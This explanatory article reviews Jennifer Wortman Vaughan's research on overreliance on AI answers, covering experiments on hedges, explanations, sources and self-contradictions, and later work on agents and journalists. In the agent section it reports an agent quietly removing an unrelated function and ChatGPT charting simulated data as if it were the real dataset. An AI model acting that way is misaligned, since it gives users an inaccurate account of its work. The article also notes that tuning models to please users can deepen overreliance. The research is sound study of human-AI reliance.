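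Some of the measures rely on self-reports, which did not always match people's behaviour. In the three groups with AI, people clicked on a source for roughly a third of the questions but said they had used their own reading of the sources for about two thirds. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it gave the same answer as the AI.

The experiment was also a single session of about twenty minutes, so it could not show whether people start to ignore hedges they see every day. None of the questions were about the participants' own health, and all had yes/no answers. People might respond differently when they are worried about a symptom, or when a hedge applies to one claim in a long piece of advice.

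A later experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, which adapted this design, suggests how much the setting matters. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each whole answer, similar to a numerical hedge, while other groups saw shaded words or a diagram. People who saw the score were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty, but the score had no significant effect on agreement (65.7% against 67.4%) or accuracy (61.7% against 65.7%). The scores came from the model itself and were not random, so the experiment is not a clean test of numbers against words. There was also less overreliance to reduce, because people who saw no uncertainty accepted about half of the wrong answers, compared with about two thirds in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. All of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants had a university degree, and they had a search panel next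 to the AI's answer.

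## Later experiments and Vaughan's view of appropriate reliance, 2024 to 2026

In the medical experiment, the researchers wrote the warnings and added them to the AI's answers. Kim and Vaughan next looked for features already present in chatbots' answers that might help people judge those answers. They worked with Q. Vera Liao, a co-author of the medical paper, and with Tania Lombrozo and Olga Russakovsky of Princeton. The team presented two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* at CHI in 2025.

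In the first study, in June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. One question was whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

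Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT how confident it was or why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the follow-up prompts raised confidence more often than they improved accuracy.

Checking sources seemed to help more. Over both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant believed it until they saw from the sources that it was wrong.

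### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The second study was a preregistered experiment in August 2024 with 308 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They saw answers from "Theta", a fictional AI, but the team did not tell them that it was right half the time. The team had tested 32 questions in a pilot and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the pilot participants answered correctly.

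Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, meaning the paragraph of supporting detail that chatbots usually give, which doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Some answers came with links to three sources. Participants could open the links, but the team asked them not to do their own searches. Each participant saw every combination of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without sources.

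| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on the right and wrong answers. With no other information, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The team attributed this to its choice of hard questions, on which the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible.

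Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, so they gave little help in judging its answers. Participants also rated the explanations equally good in both cases. When an answer had an explanation but no sources, they rated the quality of its justification 5.52 out of 7 if Theta was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

Sources did better, lowering agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raising agreement with right ones by six. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, although the six-point rise alone was not.

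Sources alone gave the highest accuracy because Theta was wrong so often. Adding an explanation to the sources raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. By the same break-even calculation as for hedges, adding the explanation improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time (8.7 / 15.2). The team made the same point without calculating a threshold, and acknowledged that Theta was far less accurate than the best systems of the time.

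Of the 308 participants, 189 did not open any links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Some of that gap may reflect who chose to click. Nearly two thirds of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer, although the links were real and mostly accurate.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers in the experiment happened to contradict themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

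This difference is weaker evidence than the results for explanations and sources, because the team did not assign the contradictions at random. They occurred on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. People also still often accepted wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The averages in the table imply that they accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, which is only slightly more.

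### Do a model's own hedges carry information?

A contradiction was a useful clue in this experiment because it appeared only with wrong answers. The hedges in the medical experiment were random, so they could not help users spot wrong answers, but hedges that a model generates itself might.

In January 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that language models seldom hedged and that people relied on confidently worded answers. When hedges are rare, people get few warnings and may read the absence of one as reassurance. Models have changed a lot since, so this finding is weak evidence about current products. Developers can check their own models by comparing how often hedged and unhedged answers are right. If the two rates are about the same, the hedges are no more informative than the random ones in the experiment.

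### Advice to developers and regulators

The 2025 team considered providing accurate sources and highlighting contradictions promising remedies, but insisted that developers test any such measure with users before release. Broken or invented links could make a wrong answer seem more credible. In the medical paper, Kim and colleagues had also called for user testing. They argued that no single wording suits every setting, and warned regulators against blanket requirements for AI systems to express uncertainty.

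Their own results support that caution. Both kinds of hedge would satisfy a rule that only required an expression of doubt, but in the main analysis only the first-person kind significantly affected accuracy. People's needs also differ, and in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan argued that transparency has to serve the needs of particular people. Vaughan likewise says on her Microsoft page that she studies whether transparency meets the needs of developers, policymakers and end users.

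Microsoft has added the medical study to its design toolkit, where *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* presents first-person hedges as an example for designers. It warns that such measures can backfire, as does the company's page on highlighting. One of its sample phrases is "I am 60% confident that…", a numerical form that the medical experiment did not test. A number is also more precise than "I'm not sure", so it can mislead people if it is poorly calibrated.

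A company may have a good commercial reason to ignore this advice. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, so a company that adds them could lose customers to a rival whose product sounds surer but is no more accurate. Those customers may never find out which answers were wrong. Training can add to the problem, because developers often tune language models on which answers people prefer. The 2025 team notes that people prefer longer, more detailed answers, and suspects that the qualities that make explanations appealing also cause overreliance. A company that aims only to please its users could therefore increase overreliance without intending to.

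Some remedies avoid this conflict. In the 2025 experiment, adding sources to a bare answer reduced overreliance and raised people's ratings of the answer's justification from 2.81 to 3.90 when Theta was wrong and from 2.58 to 4.45 when it was right. The general hedges in the medical experiment did not put people off the system, though their benefits were uncertain. The team also urged developers to judge explanations by whether they lead to appropriate reliance as well as whether people like them.

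This advice is sensible, but it gives companies no reason to follow it when the most effective warning is unpopular. Regulation could give them one. Given the objections to blanket rules, requiring companies to test their products for overreliance would make more sense than dictating what the products say.

### From accepting answers to keeping people thinking

Vaughan's interests have moved beyond whether people accept the right answers. On an older version of her Microsoft page, *Jennifer Wortman Vaughan*, she describes her focus as the transparency, interpretability and fairness of AI systems. On the current, undated page, she calls appropriate reliance, human agency and critical thought a "growing direction" in her research. She wants to know how design can encourage people to question AI outputs and put them in context. She mentions her passion for AI that "augments, rather than replaces,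 human abilities" in both versions, so her aim seems to have changed less than her research questions.

She explained the shift to Wallach on the Microsoft Research podcast of December 1, 2025. She had started with overreliance because it is relatively easy to measure, at least in the short term. She also worries about harms that are harder to measure. People may lose the ability to make independent decisions, produce less varied ideas, or lose skills they no longer practise, as pilots may when they depend on autopilot. She added "loss of joy", which happens when people hand over the parts of an activity they like.

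In her most hopeful vision, Vaughan sees AI helping people learn and think more deeply, but she does not expect this to happen by default. She has called for principles for people who build AI systems, guidance for people who use them, and ways to measure critical thinking over long periods.

The Theta experiment helps illustrate what she means. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 27.6%. Agreement rose by less than five points, so measuring agreement alone would miss most of the drop in people's desire to ask more.

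AI agents carry out tasks, such as booking flights or changing code, as well as answering questions. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sets out twelve difficulties in communication between people and agents. A person cannot always reject an agent's output after seeing it, because the agent may already have spent money or overwritten files. Overreliance can therefore begin when someone gives an agent a task it cannot do, before there is any output.

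Checking an agent's work is also harder than checking a single answer. An agent that fixes a bug may also remove an unrelated function. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT drew a chart of a well-known dataset about leaves using simulated data instead of the real data, and a person could not tell this from the chart alone. But an agent that reports every step may overwhelm its user.

Agents may also be unsure what the person wants. An agent asked for the top papers by "Peter Clark" might find several researchers with that name. It could ask which one the person means, or choose the one in the person's own field. Asking is useful because it expresses uncertainty before the agent makes a mistake, but an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists miscalibrated reliance among five main open problems in the field,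 along with poorly managed authority and poor support for disagreement.

A study of journalists shows most clearly how far Vaughan's interests now extend beyond wrong answers. In *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me* (Nishal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Vaughan and her three co-authors interviewed 20 science journalists about pitches, the short proposals that freelancers send to editors. They showed the journalists mock-ups of four AI writing tools: an open-ended chatbot, a tool that broke the work into guided steps, one that criticised the journalist's own draft, and one that wrote a pitch automatically from the journalist's past work and interests.

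The journalists were happy for AI to gather information or give feedback, as long as they decided what to use. Half of them ranked the critic first. They were much warier of AI that came up with the main idea or wrote the draft, because many do their thinking while they write. One compared pitching to going to the gym, because it is painful but nobody else can do it for you. Some had similar reservations about letting AI adjust their writing voice.

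These objections would apply even if the AI made no mistakes. A flawless draft would still deprive the journalist of the work of deciding what the story is about. Nishal and colleagues mention earlier research in which writers who adapted AI-written paragraphs produced better text than writers who received only single sentences, but were less satisfied and felt less ownership of the work.

Journalists also have to earn a living, and pitching is unpaid. Five of the 20 ranked the automatic writer first, even though it gave them the least control. The study records what people said about imaginary tools in interviews of 60 to 80 minutes, so it cannot show what they would do with a real one on a deadline, or whether their skills would decline over several years.

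### When people cannot tell right from wrong

One objection to defining appropriate reliance as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones is that people usually consult an AI because they do not know the answer. Anyone who could tell right answers from wrong ones would hardly need the AI. People also cannot rely on how sure they feel. In cases where Theta gave both an explanation and sources, participants' average confidence in their own answers was 5.83 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.61 when it was wrong.

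The definition does fail in this way as advice to users. It makes more sense as a standard for designers, who can test different versions of a system on questions with known answers. The users do not need to know which answers were right. Vaughan's remark that overreliance is relatively easy to measure fits this reading.

Users also have more basis for judging an answer than the objection allows, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Few people know what share of South Americans live in Brazil, but anyone who compares 213 million with 430 million can see that it is not two thirds. Sources also give people a way to check answers. This is why Bansal and colleagues treat helping people verify an agent's work as a basic requirement. But most people in the Theta experiment accepted the answer about Brazil and others like it, so the opportunity to check is not enough.

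When checking an AI's answer is impossible or too slow, people need a rule for deciding whether to believe the AI or themselves. Under Fok and Weld's version of appropriate reliance, people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. This is easier than spotting each error, but they still need a fair idea of how good both they and the AI are at the kind of question they are asking.

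Neither version helps much with questions that have no correct answer. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who ask chatbots to settle personal matters, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. In 68,000 prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations, this use increased between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger people. The team also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 volunteers. Many had not realised they were using AI this way, and volunteers expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis.

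An experimenter cannot count cases of overreliance on such questions, because there are no correct answers to check against. A person may still be relying too much on a chatbot if they let it make a choice they would rather have thought through. Cheng and colleagues want chatbots to support people's own deliberation on these questions, an aim close to the critical engagement that Vaughan now studies.
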